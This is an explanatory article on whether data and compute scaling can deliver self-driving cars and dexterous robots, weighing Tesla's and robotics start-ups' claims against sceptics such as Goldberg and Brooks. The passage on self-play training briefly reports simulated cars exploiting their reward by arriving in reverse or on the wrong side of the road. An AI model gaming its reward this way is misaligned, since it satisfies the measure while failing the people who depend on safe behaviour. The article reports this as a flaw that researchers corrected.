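# Can data and compute scaling deliver self-driving cars and capable robots?

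## What scaling laws are, and how machines learn to drive and handle objects

Self-driving cars and robots that handle objects must both turn a stream of sensor readings into movement, many times a second, in places their builders never saw. Most developers now use machine learning for this, in which a program adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large body of examples. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are built the same way. As developers added parameters, text and computing power, those models improved so regularly that researchers could describe the improvement with a formula, called a scaling law, and use it to forecast how well a larger model would perform before paying to train it.

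Engineers disagree about whether this recipe also works for physical machines. Some expect that enough data and computing power will produce cars that need no human driver and robots that can work in any kitchen. Others hold that the recipe fails in the physical world because the data cost too much and mistakes do damage. A third group expects learning to succeed only when combined with maps, richer sensors and hand-designed safety checks.

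### Loss and power laws

Training needs a measure of how wrong a model is, called the loss. A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one in two, 2.3 if it was one in ten, and zero if it was 1. Researchers average this loss over text that the model did not see in training.

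Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in model size, amount of data and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOPs). In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For instance, doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95, whether the model started small or large. The network's internal proportions had little effect on the loss.

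The fitted exponent for compute was 0.050, so loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which cuts it by about 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute (2^(1/0.05) = 2^20).

The form in general use today comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

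L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The term A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size. It shrinks as N grows, at a rate set by the exponent α, and the constant A sets its scale. B/D^β is the corresponding term for limited data. E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain with unlimited data and compute. Text has an irreducible loss because many words could follow a phrase like "she opened the", and no model can always predict which one the writer picked. Predicting human driving has one too, because two competent drivers stuck behind the same slow lorry may do different things.

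van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give the fitted values as E ≈ 1.69, A ≈ 406, B ≈ 411, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. These imply that the reducible part of the loss, everything above E, falls with compute at an exponent of about 0.15. Ten times the compute then cuts it by about 30%, and some ninety times the compute halves it. That looks far more generous than the 11% and the factor of a million, but most of the difference is bookkeeping. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss without a floor, which amounts to treating all of it as reducible. With E split off, the remainder is small and shrinks faster. Anyone who compares an exponent from robotics with one from language has to check which of the two quantities it describes.

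### How to split a budget between model size and data

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with fixed compute, a larger model must be trained on less data. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most additional compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, they recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, by a factor of about 3.2 each for the same increase in compute. They attributed the earlier result partly to a training schedule that Kaplan's team had not adjusted to the length of each run, and partly to the fact that most of the models in that study were small.

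The equal split follows from the formula. Minimising L for a fixed C gives a best model size proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and a best dataset size proportional to C^(α/(α+β)). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the ratio of data to parameters stays nearly constant because α and β are nearly equal. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter.

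Hoffmann's team tested the rule by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, against 60.0% for Gopher. According to the formula, the gain came from the extra data, which cut the data penalty from 0.25 to 0.16, while the smaller size raised the size penalty from 0.05 to 0.08. The predicted loss, which includes a floor of 1.69, fell only from 1.99 to 1.94, so a small change in loss can go with a large change in what a model can do.

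The rule has limits even for text. It minimises the compute used in training but ignores the compute needed to run the finished model, so developers often train small models on far more data than it recommends. Van Duijn and colleagues put Meta's LLaMA-3 8B at about 1,900 tokens per parameter. Running compute also matters for a car or robot whose model has to respond in a fraction of a second on an onboard computer. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula fitted the training runs it was based on well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute between those runs and the target grew.

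### Why text suited the recipe

Kaplan and colleagues called language a natural domain for such a study, partly because so much text exists. People had already written it for their own reasons and put it online. The team collected its training set of about 20 million documents by following links that Reddit users had posted. A program can split a novel, a recipe and a court ruling into tokens from the same list of about 50,000, so a model can train on all of them in the same way. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each step is the next token.

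A language model in training also makes billions of wrong guesses, and each one uses only a little electricity. When a physical car or robot makes a mistake, someone may have to repair a bumper or put a cup back on the table before the next attempt.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the usual budget calculation: every unit of data is equally informative, compute is the only cost, and a lower loss means a better model. These simplifications are tolerable for text. Whether they hold for self-driving cars and robots depends largely on how those machines get their training data.

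### How driving and robot models learn

The traditional self-driving system is modular. A perception module finds cars, people and lane markings in the sensor data, a prediction module estimates where the cars and people will go, a planning module picks a path, and a control module turns the path into steering and braking. Engineers can test each module separately and often see which one failed. The weakness is in the connections between modules. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a perception module may score well on detecting objects while missing what the planner needs, and that each hand-over discards information from the original sensor data.

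An end-to-end model replaces the separately designed stages with one neural network that turns sensor input into driving or robot commands. An early example, ALVINN, mapped road images to steering commands in the late 1980s. Inputs today may include several cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), the car's own speed, a detailed map and a route instruction. The output is sometimes steering and throttle commands, but more often a planned path for the next few seconds. Many current systems still compute an internal picture of lanes and vehicles along the way. Guan and colleagues count these as end-to-end as long as training adjusts every stage to improve the final driving plan.

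Robot models have the same basic structure. They take in camera images, joint angles and often a written instruction, and they output target positions for the joints or the gripper. Some robots also have touch sensors.

Most of these models start with imitation learning, which means training on recorded human actions. For each recorded moment, the model is given what the human saw and learns to assign a high probability to what the human did. The loss can be the negative logarithm of that probability, as in a language model, with actions in place of words. Driving records accumulate as people drive, but robot records are slow to collect because they usually require teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot's arms from a distance. *Physical AI* cites DROID, a dataset of 76,000 recordings that took 50 people at 13 institutions a year to collect.

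When a model learns by copying, a small mistake takes the car or robot arm into a situation the human demonstrator never encountered. The model has no example to follow there, so its next action is worse. Suppose the model errs with probability ε at each of a task's T steps and never recovers from its first error. An early error then spoils nearly every later step, and the expected damage is on the order of T²ε, so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the damage. *Physical AI* reports this bound and a remedy called DAgger, in which an expert labels the correct action in situations the model reaches. With DAgger, the damage grows only in proportion to T if the expert could recover from a single wrong action. In practice, people find it hard to say what a robot should have done when they weren't controlling it. Many teams let a human take over when things go wrong and record the correction.

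Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The model tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the outcome, and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Because early attempts are terrible, training usually happens in simulation. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to drive among copies of themselves, with a reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. A car trained this way may learn to arrive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, because the reward penalizes neither. The team therefore added a penalty for deviating from a small model trained to imitate 30 minutes of human driving.

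After about 60 simulated years, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card, their car caused a collision in 0.7% of test scenes with replayed human traffic. The rate was 2.1% without the human data and 1.6% for an imitation model trained on 52 days of recordings. That is a striking reduction in human data, but the scenes last only nine seconds, and the car gets its neighbours' positions from the simulator, whereas a real car has to work them out from its sensors.

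Because of such differences between a simulator and the world, models trained in simulation perform worse on physical machines, a loss called the sim-to-real gap. According to *Physical AI*, robots trained to walk in simulation now routinely do so in the real world without further training, while handling objects typically still takes some real data. Developers mix all these methods. For a 2026 driving competition, *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combined imitation learning with reinforcement learning in a simulator, then added a filter that discards any proposed path likely to cause a collision or leave the road.

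### Levels, disengagements and tests

The industry grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5, a scale defined in SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 2, the system steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human must constantly supervise it. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system. At Level 4, the system drives without a human within defined places and conditions, such as one city in ordinary weather. Waymo's driverless taxis are the example in Božović's *If Waymo Cars Are Level 4 Automation* (2026). The levels are designed to describe who is responsible for what, not how well the system drives. A driver who ignores the road while a Level 1 system is running is still the driver, and a Level 2 system could in principle drive more smoothly than a Level 4 one.

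A disengagement occurs when a human takes over from the self-driving system or the system switches itself off. California used to require companies to report every disengagement during testing, but dropped the requirement in 2026. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules explains that the count revealed little about safety because it included precautionary and routine takeovers. A critical disengagement is a takeover to avoid danger or a serious traffic violation. Even critical disengagements depend on the judgement of the person at the wheel, who cannot know what the car would have done without the takeover.

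Developers test a driving model in two main ways before it reaches the road. Open-loop evaluation compares the model's predictions with a recording, for example by measuring how many metres its planned path lies from the path the human took. It is easy to run and repeat, but the model's mistakes don't affect what happens next, and the measured distance doesn't show how dangerous an error is. Half a metre matters far more beside a cyclist than on an empty road. In closed-loop evaluation, the model controls a simulated or real machine, and its actions affect what happens next. Some tests fall between the two. Cornelisse and colleagues use replayed traffic in which the tested car moves freely, but everyone else follows the recording and will drive into it if it stops unexpectedly.

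### Three meanings of "scaling works"

Someone who says that scaling works for cars or robots may mean only that the model's loss falls along a smooth curve as data and compute increase, which means it gets better at predicting recorded human actions. Researchers can test this on recordings, without running a car or robot. It is the claim closest to what the language studies established.

A stronger claim about scaling is that it raises task success, so that the robot completes more of its attempts and the car more of its routes. Lower loss does not guarantee this. *Physical AI* cites robomimic, a robot study in which the version of a model with the lowest loss on held-out data performed significantly worse than the version that succeeded most often at the task. In driving, *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) cites work in which extra imitation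 data kept improving open-loop scores while closed-loop gains levelled off. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a similar gap in language models, where larger models did worse on some tasks because a wrong answer was the more probable text.

The most ambitious meaning is that a machine becomes safe enough to work without a human. A warehouse robot that succeeds in 95 attempts out of 100 may be worth having if someone is nearby to deal with the other five. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to step in just before a crash, and the failures that matter most are so rare that an ordinary test may not include one. Under California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a maker of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it may apply to deploy. It must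 also submit a safety case, a structured argument that covers the vehicle's hardware, its software and the way the company runs its fleet. A curve of falling loss could support part of that argument, but most of it would need other evidence.

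## The case that more data and compute will be enough

The belief that scale will be enough rests on a reading of the history of artificial intelligence. Its best-known statement is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and eventually a more general method that uses far more computation overtakes them. He attributes this to the falling price of computing. A researcher with a fixed amount of compute has little choice but to add human knowledge, and most projects end before more compute arrives. Sutton names search, in which a program tries many possible continuations, and learning as the two kinds of method that keep improving as compute grows.

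His examples come from four fields. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode what human players understand. The same shift happened in Go 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition contest sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Vision researchers replaced their hand-designed edge and shape detectors with neural networks. Those networks still include some human design, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image.

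Sutton sets no timetable. He says the extra compute becomes available over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project" and general methods win "in the long run", which in language processing meant decades. He also grants that human knowledge always helps in the short term, so his argument doesn't rule out a company using detailed maps to get driverless taxis onto the road this decade.

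None of his examples is a car or a robot, and the essay is more about computation than data. A Go program can play itself millions of times, so more compute gives it more experience. Cars and robots must get much of their experience from the physical world, which is why people who apply the lesson to them talk about data as much as compute.

### Tesla's version

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that cameras capture enough information to drive, because people drive by sight and engineers designed road signs, lane markings and brake lights for human eyes. The remaining problem, in his view, is learning to interpret that information. Tesla's cars therefore drive without lidar.

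Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, set out the rest of the argument in two conference talks, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) and *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). He estimates that 30 seconds of video from seven or eight cameras, together with the route and the car's speed, come to about two billion tokens. The network has to reduce these to two tokens, the next steering command and the next acceleration. With so much input, it can easily learn a coincidental pattern, such as drivers braking when tree branches shake. Elluswamy's remedy is to train on a lot of varied data, in which such coincidences don't recur consistently.

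Elluswamy shows a video in which a car ahead loses control and spins away from the Tesla's lane towards a barrier. The Tesla brakes at about 4 metres per second squared before the other car hits the barrier and bounces back. He credits training on many rare events of this kind. A single video can't establish how often the software reacts this well, but in this case the cameras did capture enough information for it to react.

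A larger fleet encounters more rare events. Tesla's customers had driven more than 27.5 billion kilometres (about 17.1 billion miles) with its driver assistance (presumably FSD) by November 2026, according to a company statement in 新浪汽车's *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里* (2026). Waymo's cars have driven a little over 200 million miles autonomously, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. A situation that comes up once in 100 million miles would have come up about 170 times in Tesla's total and twice in Waymo's. Elluswamy adds that a test team can't easily stage such scenes, because it would have to reproduce the position and speed of every vehicle.

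Elluswamy speaks of 500 years of driving footage, more than Tesla could ever store, so software has to pick out the clips worth collecting. It does this with triggers, some of which are conditions that engineers write and others small neural networks that each look for one kind of scene. The software can also compare what the driving model predicted with what happened next, and a large gap suggests a situation the model has not yet learned. Triggers also work while a person is driving. Tesla then trains on the selected clips and keeps some for testing, because a random sample would consist mostly of uneventful highway driving.

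### The 10-billion-mile estimate

In a January 2026 post quoted in CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026), Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data because reality has a "super long tail of complexity". The long tail is the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. Musk had earlier given about 6 billion miles as the threshold for broad regulatory approval, according to TeslaMagz.

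Tesla's public count of FSD miles passed 10 billion in May 2026. Carscoops reported that 3.7 billion of them were in cities and that the fleet was adding about 29 million a day. The November total implies roughly 40 million a day since May. Tesla still has not released unsupervised FSD to its customers. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that, on its October 2026 call, Tesla promised the feature for 2027.

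That does not refute Musk's estimate, because he called 10 billion miles necessary and did not say they would be sufficient. He was also talking about training data, whereas the public count includes every uneventful mile that Tesla discards and leaves out the clips that triggers catch while people drive themselves. During FSD miles, the software is driving, so an imitation model has no human action to copy unless the driver takes over. The news site Electrek doubts that reaching any particular mileage will deliver autonomy, because some data is more useful than other data, which is also the premise of Elluswamy's filtering.

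### One network for every road

Elluswamy argues for an end-to-end model largely because driving involves judgements that nobody can write down well. When a deep puddle covers the lane, most drivers who can clearly see that the road is empty use the oncoming lane to go around it. A programmer would have to assign one penalty to driving through the puddle and another to entering the oncoming lane, then adjust both for speed and visibility. The network learns this trade-off from recordings of human drivers. Elluswamy also wants to avoid a "whack-a-mole problem", in which the fix for one situation breaks another. If all the difficult cases go into the same training set and the network is large enough to fit them, it should improve on all of them at once.

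Such a network should also need no separate preparation for each city. Tesla's takes navigation maps as input, but not the high-definition maps that some competitors build. Elluswamy says Tesla used "literally zero China data" to train the software it first shipped in China. His clips show the software reversing a car a long way along a narrow mountain road to let an oncoming car pass. He chose those clips and tells his audience that he has shown mostly successes. By June 2026, Tesla was shipping the software to 1.3 million vehicles in North America, Europe, China, South Korea and Australia.

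Alex Kendall, the head of the British company Wayve, makes a similar argument in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. He says established developers use deep learning inside each component but still depend on hand-built interfaces and high-definition maps. Wayve has moved from a single driving network to what he describes as a more general-purpose intelligence.

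Elluswamy does not think copying drivers is enough, because good open-loop results may not carry over to the road. He calls evaluation the hardest of Tesla's problems. To address this, Tesla trains a second network on the same recordings with inputs and outputs swapped. Given recent video and a driving action, it generates what all eight cameras would show next. Tesla connects the two networks so the driving model can steer through generated video for minutes at a time.

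Engineers can use Tesla's learned simulator to replay an old failure, such as a car passing too close to someone walking a dog, and check whether newer software leaves more room. They can also make a neighbouring car cut in, or run reinforcement learning inside the simulator. Extra compute now produces extra experience, which is the closest Tesla comes to the self-play that worked in Go. But the simulator only approximates the world, unlike the exact rules available to a Go program, and it is probably least accurate for the rare events that matter most.

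### The roboticists' version

Robot companies don't have millions of machines in customers' hands, so they rely on transfer, the idea that what a model learns from one task, robot body or kind of data will help it with others. When the start-up Physical Intelligence introduced its first model, π0, in 2024, it pointed out that general language models had overtaken specialised ones at the tasks those were built for because of their broader training, and it expected the same to happen in robotics.

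Much of the data for broad training comes from the web. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the field's "GPT-3 moment" to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. Google had taught RT-2, a language model trained on text and images, to output robot actions. Physical Intelligence similarly starts from an open model that Google trained on images and text, and adds a module that generates continuous movements.

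Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the company and a Berkeley professor, described the benefit as common sense in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. A model with this background can guess what will happen on a floor with a "slippery" sign without having slipped there first. He thinks handling objects is harder than driving in some ways but easier to start with, because a robot that folds a shirt badly can try again and learn from the correction. A useful robot with a narrow job could therefore start a data flywheel, in which deployed robots collect data that improves them, and the improvement allows more deployment.

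Levine also expects models to recombine skills, as a language model does when it writes a recipe in phonetic symbols that people normally use only for single words. His team noticed something similar by accident. A laundry robot that had picked up two T-shirts at once threw the second back into the bin because it was in the way, and it did this again every time the team tested it. A robot also stood a tipped-over shopping bag upright. Nobody had asked for data on that, though Levine is sure that someone had picked up the bag at some point.

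Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports a later, more deliberate test of transfer. A pair of heavy industrial arms folded T-shirts, although the training data included folding only by other robots, one of them much smaller and quite different in how it moves. The Decoder gives the success rate as 80%. Human operators with an average of 375 hours of teleoperation experience did about equally well on their first attempts with the unfamiliar arms. The operators would presumably improve with practice, so the comparison is a better measure of transfer than of reliability.

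The same model, asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, completed only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The team searched the training data and found two of its own recordings of a robot handling an air fryer, plus some footage from a public dataset. The attempt is impressive given so few examples, but finding them also shows how hard it is to establish that a task is new to a model trained on so much data.

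### Buying physical data

A robot that could learn from watching people would need far less teleoperation. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) had people do household tasks while wearing cameras on their heads and wrists. Software reconstructed their hand movements in 3D, and the team trained a robot model on those movements as if they came from another robot. For each task, the team collected three to five hours of human recordings and mixed them in equal parts with robot data from a related task.

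| Task shown only in the human recordings | Robot data only | With human data |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table with new objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) describes the gain from adding human recordings as roughly twofold. That is true of the first two tasks, but the simple average of all four rose from about 42% to 66%, a factor of 1.6. The gain also depended on earlier robot training, which matters more for the scaling argument. Models with little or no such training gained little from the human recordings, and the gain grew as the robot data covered more scenes, tasks and bodies. In egg sorting, a model without human recordings stopped improving after about 60% of the robot dataset,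 but with them it kept improving. If this pattern holds, collecting more robot data will also make human video more useful.

Videos of people doing tasks are cheap to collect. The robot maker Figure has gathered over 16 million of them in 108 countries, according to 机器之心's *宇树风波后，具身智能还值得相信吗？* (2026). This took four months, and Figure paid contributors $15 million, less than a dollar per video. DROID, by comparison, took a year to reach 76,000 robot recordings. Figure plans to spend over $1 billion on data and compute in the following 12 months. However, these videos contain no robot actions. Other cheap videos may also be less useful than those from Kareer's experiment, whose contributors wore special cameras and repeated each task with their hands in view.

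Levine told Patel that more of the same data should teach a robot more tasks, but that his company was still working out what to scale to improve speed, robustness and the handling of unusual cases. He estimated that the company's dataset was 10 to 100 times smaller than those used to train models on images and text, and said that nobody knew how much data would be enough.

### What the position predicts

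Sutton's essay sets no date, so a missed deadline can't refute it, but its applications to cars and robots are easier to test. If they are right, closed-loop driving and task completion should keep improving, along with loss, as data and compute grow. Generalist AI, another robotics start-up, reports that its GEN-0 model improves smoothly in this way. A lasting slowdown while data and compute keep growing would count against the position, especially if systems with more hand-built parts kept improving.

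If skills transfer between tasks and robots, each new task or robot should need less new data than the last. Outsiders can now check this, because Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets companies adapt its models with their own recordings. If the hours of data needed for a comparable new job don't fall from one model to the next, the models are accumulating skills without getting better at learning new ones.

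If more data and compute are enough, Tesla's serious errors per mile should keep falling with the same cameras, including in rare situations, and its cars should not need detailed maps of new cities. If Tesla had to add lidar before it could remove the driver, the argument for using only cameras would be wrong, but the argument for end-to-end learning could still be right. Tesla's deadline for unsupervised FSD in customer cars is 2027. Levine gives about even odds that a robot will be able to run a household by itself by 2030.

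## The case that physical interaction resists scaling

Most household tasks are easy for people but have historically been hard for robots. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that programmers could fairly easily get a computer to play checkers or score well on an intelligence test, but struggled to make a machine see and move as well as a one-year-old child. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that evolution had refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how much work they involve.

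*Embodied intelligence in 2026* (2026) lists tasks that machines still can't do reliably, such as folding a towel, plugging in a USB cable or picking up a sock. The towel is already a doubtful example, because in April 2026 Generalist showed its model GEN-1 folding 86 T-shirts in a row without help. Moravec's paradox is a reason not to judge how hard a task is for machines by how hard it feels to us, but it doesn't show whether more data would help. Sceptics have several reasons for thinking that scaling will work poorly for robot hands, and some of these have held up better than others.

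### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist and co-founder of the warehouse-robot company Ambi Robotics, blames robots' slow progress on a shortage of data. In a *Science Robotics* editorial, *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train large models. The largest set of teleoperated robot recordings contained about one year of data and had taken nearly that long to collect. At that rate, he wrote, a robot with as much data as ChatGPT was 100,000 years away. In *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he told The Robot Report that teleoperation is slow because eight hours of work produce only eight hours of data.

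The language side of the estimate is about right. LLaMA-3 8B was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. A person reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would take about 90,000 years to read them, assuming three-quarters of a word per token. But nobody knows whether a robot needs as many years of data as a language model. Goldberg expects it to need more, because physical work is more complex. It might need less if it starts from a model already trained on web data.

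The robot side of the comparison was out of date within months. By November 2025, Generalist had over 270,000 hours of recordings and was adding 10,000 a week, according to Aigazine. By April 2026 it had over half a million hours, or about 57 years. At 10,000 hours a week, this one company collects about 60 years of recordings per calendar year. Reaching 100,000 years would take about 1,700 years at that pace, or about ten if the pace doubled every year.

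Driving looks different. It takes about 32,000 years to drive 8.4 billion miles at an average of 30 mph, and Tesla's customers have now driven about twice that distance with driver assistance. The table uses the same speed to convert all miles to time.

| Data | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest teleoperated robot dataset, August 2025 | about 9,000 | 1 |
| Ambi's package-sorting robots, over four years | about 190,000 | 22 |
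| Generalist's recordings, April 2026 | over 500,000 | 57 |
| Waymo's autonomous driving, December 2026 | about 6.7 million | 760 |
| Tesla's driver assistance, November 2026 | about 570 million | 65,000 |
| Text and images behind a large model | about 880 million | 100,000 |

Tesla has over a thousand times as many hours of data as Generalist, and the same order of magnitude as the language models. Waymo carries passengers with nobody at the wheel after about 760 years of autonomous driving, just over 1% of Tesla's total. So a shortage of raw data is a weak explanation for why Tesla's customers must still supervise their cars, though it remains a plausible explanation for the limits of robot hands.

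The difference comes from who pays to collect the data. People buy and drive cars anyway, and 1.48 million customers had active FSD subscriptions in June 2026, according to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). Nobody has a comparable use for an unfinished humanoid. Tesla plans to send the first Optimus robots from its new production line to an "Optimus Academy" to collect training data.

Goldberg assumes that robot training data must combine video with robot motion commands. Generalist's GEN-1 model directly challenges this, because its main training used no robot data. The data came from people wearing pincers that recorded what they saw and the small movements of their hands, as *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes. Generalist then added about one hour of robot data per task. Average success on the tasks it reported was 99%, compared with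 64% for its previous model and 19% for a model without the main training. These were simple jobs, such as packing phones and folding boxes, and Generalist acknowledges that other tasks it tried did not reach 99%. Still, the gap in robot data is much smaller for a company that needs only an hour of it per job.

Goldberg also considered internet video, of which YouTube holds about 35,000 years, but he thought that recovering precise finger movements from flat images was too unreliable for training robots and would remain so for the foreseeable future. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) nevertheless got useful training from imprecise movements. They used existing software to estimate hand movements in 20,854 hours of video, most of it from head-mounted cameras. Training on these estimates, then on a small amount of matched human and robot data, raised average success by 54% over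 a model without either. The matched data included only four hours of robot recordings, although most of the test tasks also required 100 teleoperated demonstrations each. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), success also rose with each addition of human video while the amount of robot data stayed fixed. However, most YouTube videos aren't filmed from the viewpoint of the person doing the task, and hands are often hidden or out of frame, so these results don't show that all 35,000 years are usable.

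### What a camera can't feel

Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that robots trained on video would still be clumsy even if there were no shortage of it, because video shows where fingers go but not how hard they press. He is criticizing Figure and Tesla, which had both announced plans to train humanoids on videos of people doing everyday tasks. Brooks led a robotics group at MIT, and his companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the factory robot Baxter. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

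His best evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and the task takes her about four times as long. She fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and struggles to turn another the right way round. She could still see, and could still feel the forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand. The anaesthetic had blocked only a small part of the hand's dense network of touch receptors. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 of them, including about 1,000 at each fingertip, and some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip.

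Brooks also disputes Sutton's account of this history. He argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models learned from data that engineers had first shaped around human senses. Speech software typically cuts sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and splits each into frequency bands, using techniques developed to carry voices over telephone lines. Language models depend on writing, which people invented to send words to someone elsewhere. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch, so nobody knows which parts of the signal a robot would need.

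Some of the best objections are in the comments under the essay. One reader pointed out that sceptics used to say the same about language: a machine that only sees words can't learn what they mean, because it has no access to the things they refer to. Language models went on to do more than that argument suggested, and Brooks admits that their success surprised him too. Another reader noted that the woman with the match had learned the task with a sense of touch and then lost that sense, whereas a robot that never had touch could learn to rely on other signals. Brooks replied that he was claiming only that ordinary cameras alone won't be enough, and that he had nothing against other sensors. He gave the example of reaching into a bag without looking and pulling out the right object.

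Camera-guided robots have since done more than his essay would suggest. Zheng and colleagues used a robot that had five-fingered hands with 22 controllable joints. It learned to rub a single card loose from a tightly stacked deck, unscrew bottle caps and move liquid with a syringe, using images from three cameras and readings of its own joint positions. Two of the cameras sat on its wrists facing the palms, where they could capture much of what fingertips would normally feel. The team ran only 10 to 16 trials per trained model on each task, which is enough to show that a robot can learn the skill but gives little evidence of how reliable it would be in a factory.

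Touch sensors are improving too. The MIDAS hand has 283 sensing points, each measuring force in three directions, and its parts cost less than $3,000, according to Pei (2026) in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*. Brooks himself praises an MIT device in which a robot hand sits about 10 centimetres from the wearer's hand and copies its movements. The robot hand records touch while the wearer feels some of the resistance at the joints. But Pei finds little evidence that models trained with one touch sensor work with another, which supports Brooks's point about formats. Two laboratories with different touch sensors can't simply pool their data the way developers can pool text from different websites, which all breaks down into the same tokens.

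Some developers leave out touch-sensitive skin and estimate contact from the forces on a finger's tendons or motors. Brooks doubts that this can replace sensors on the surface. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he forecast that dexterity good enough to deploy "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". That prediction would be easier to score if he had named some tasks, because a robot could pack phones faster than a person and still be far worse at buttoning a shirt in the dark.

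### Why simulation works better for walking than for grasping

Simulation avoids the shortage of recordings, and it has worked well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. But Goldberg calls it "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects.

A drone touches only air, and engineers can measure its mass, thrust and drag. If the simulator has the drag slightly wrong, the real drone drifts a few centimetres and corrects itself. Walking involves contact, but a foot mostly meets hard ground in brief, similar steps, and the next step can make up for an error in the last one.

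Holding a wine glass leaves less room for error. If two fingertips press on opposite sides of the glass, each with force N, friction can support a weight of at most 2μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction, which measures how well the surfaces grip. A 300-gram glass weighs about 3 newtons, so if μ is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 3 newtons. If the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.25, the minimum doubles to 6 newtons, and a grip that held a dry glass in simulation can drop the wet one.

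Errors in position do similar damage. Consider a fingertip that compresses by 1 millimetre for every 10 newtons and is meant to press with 3 newtons. It applies no force if it stops 0.3 millimetres short, and 13 newtons if it goes 1 millimetre too far. A simulator also has to model how friction changes across a surface and how a soft object bends. It can get all of this slightly wrong and still produce a convincing picture.

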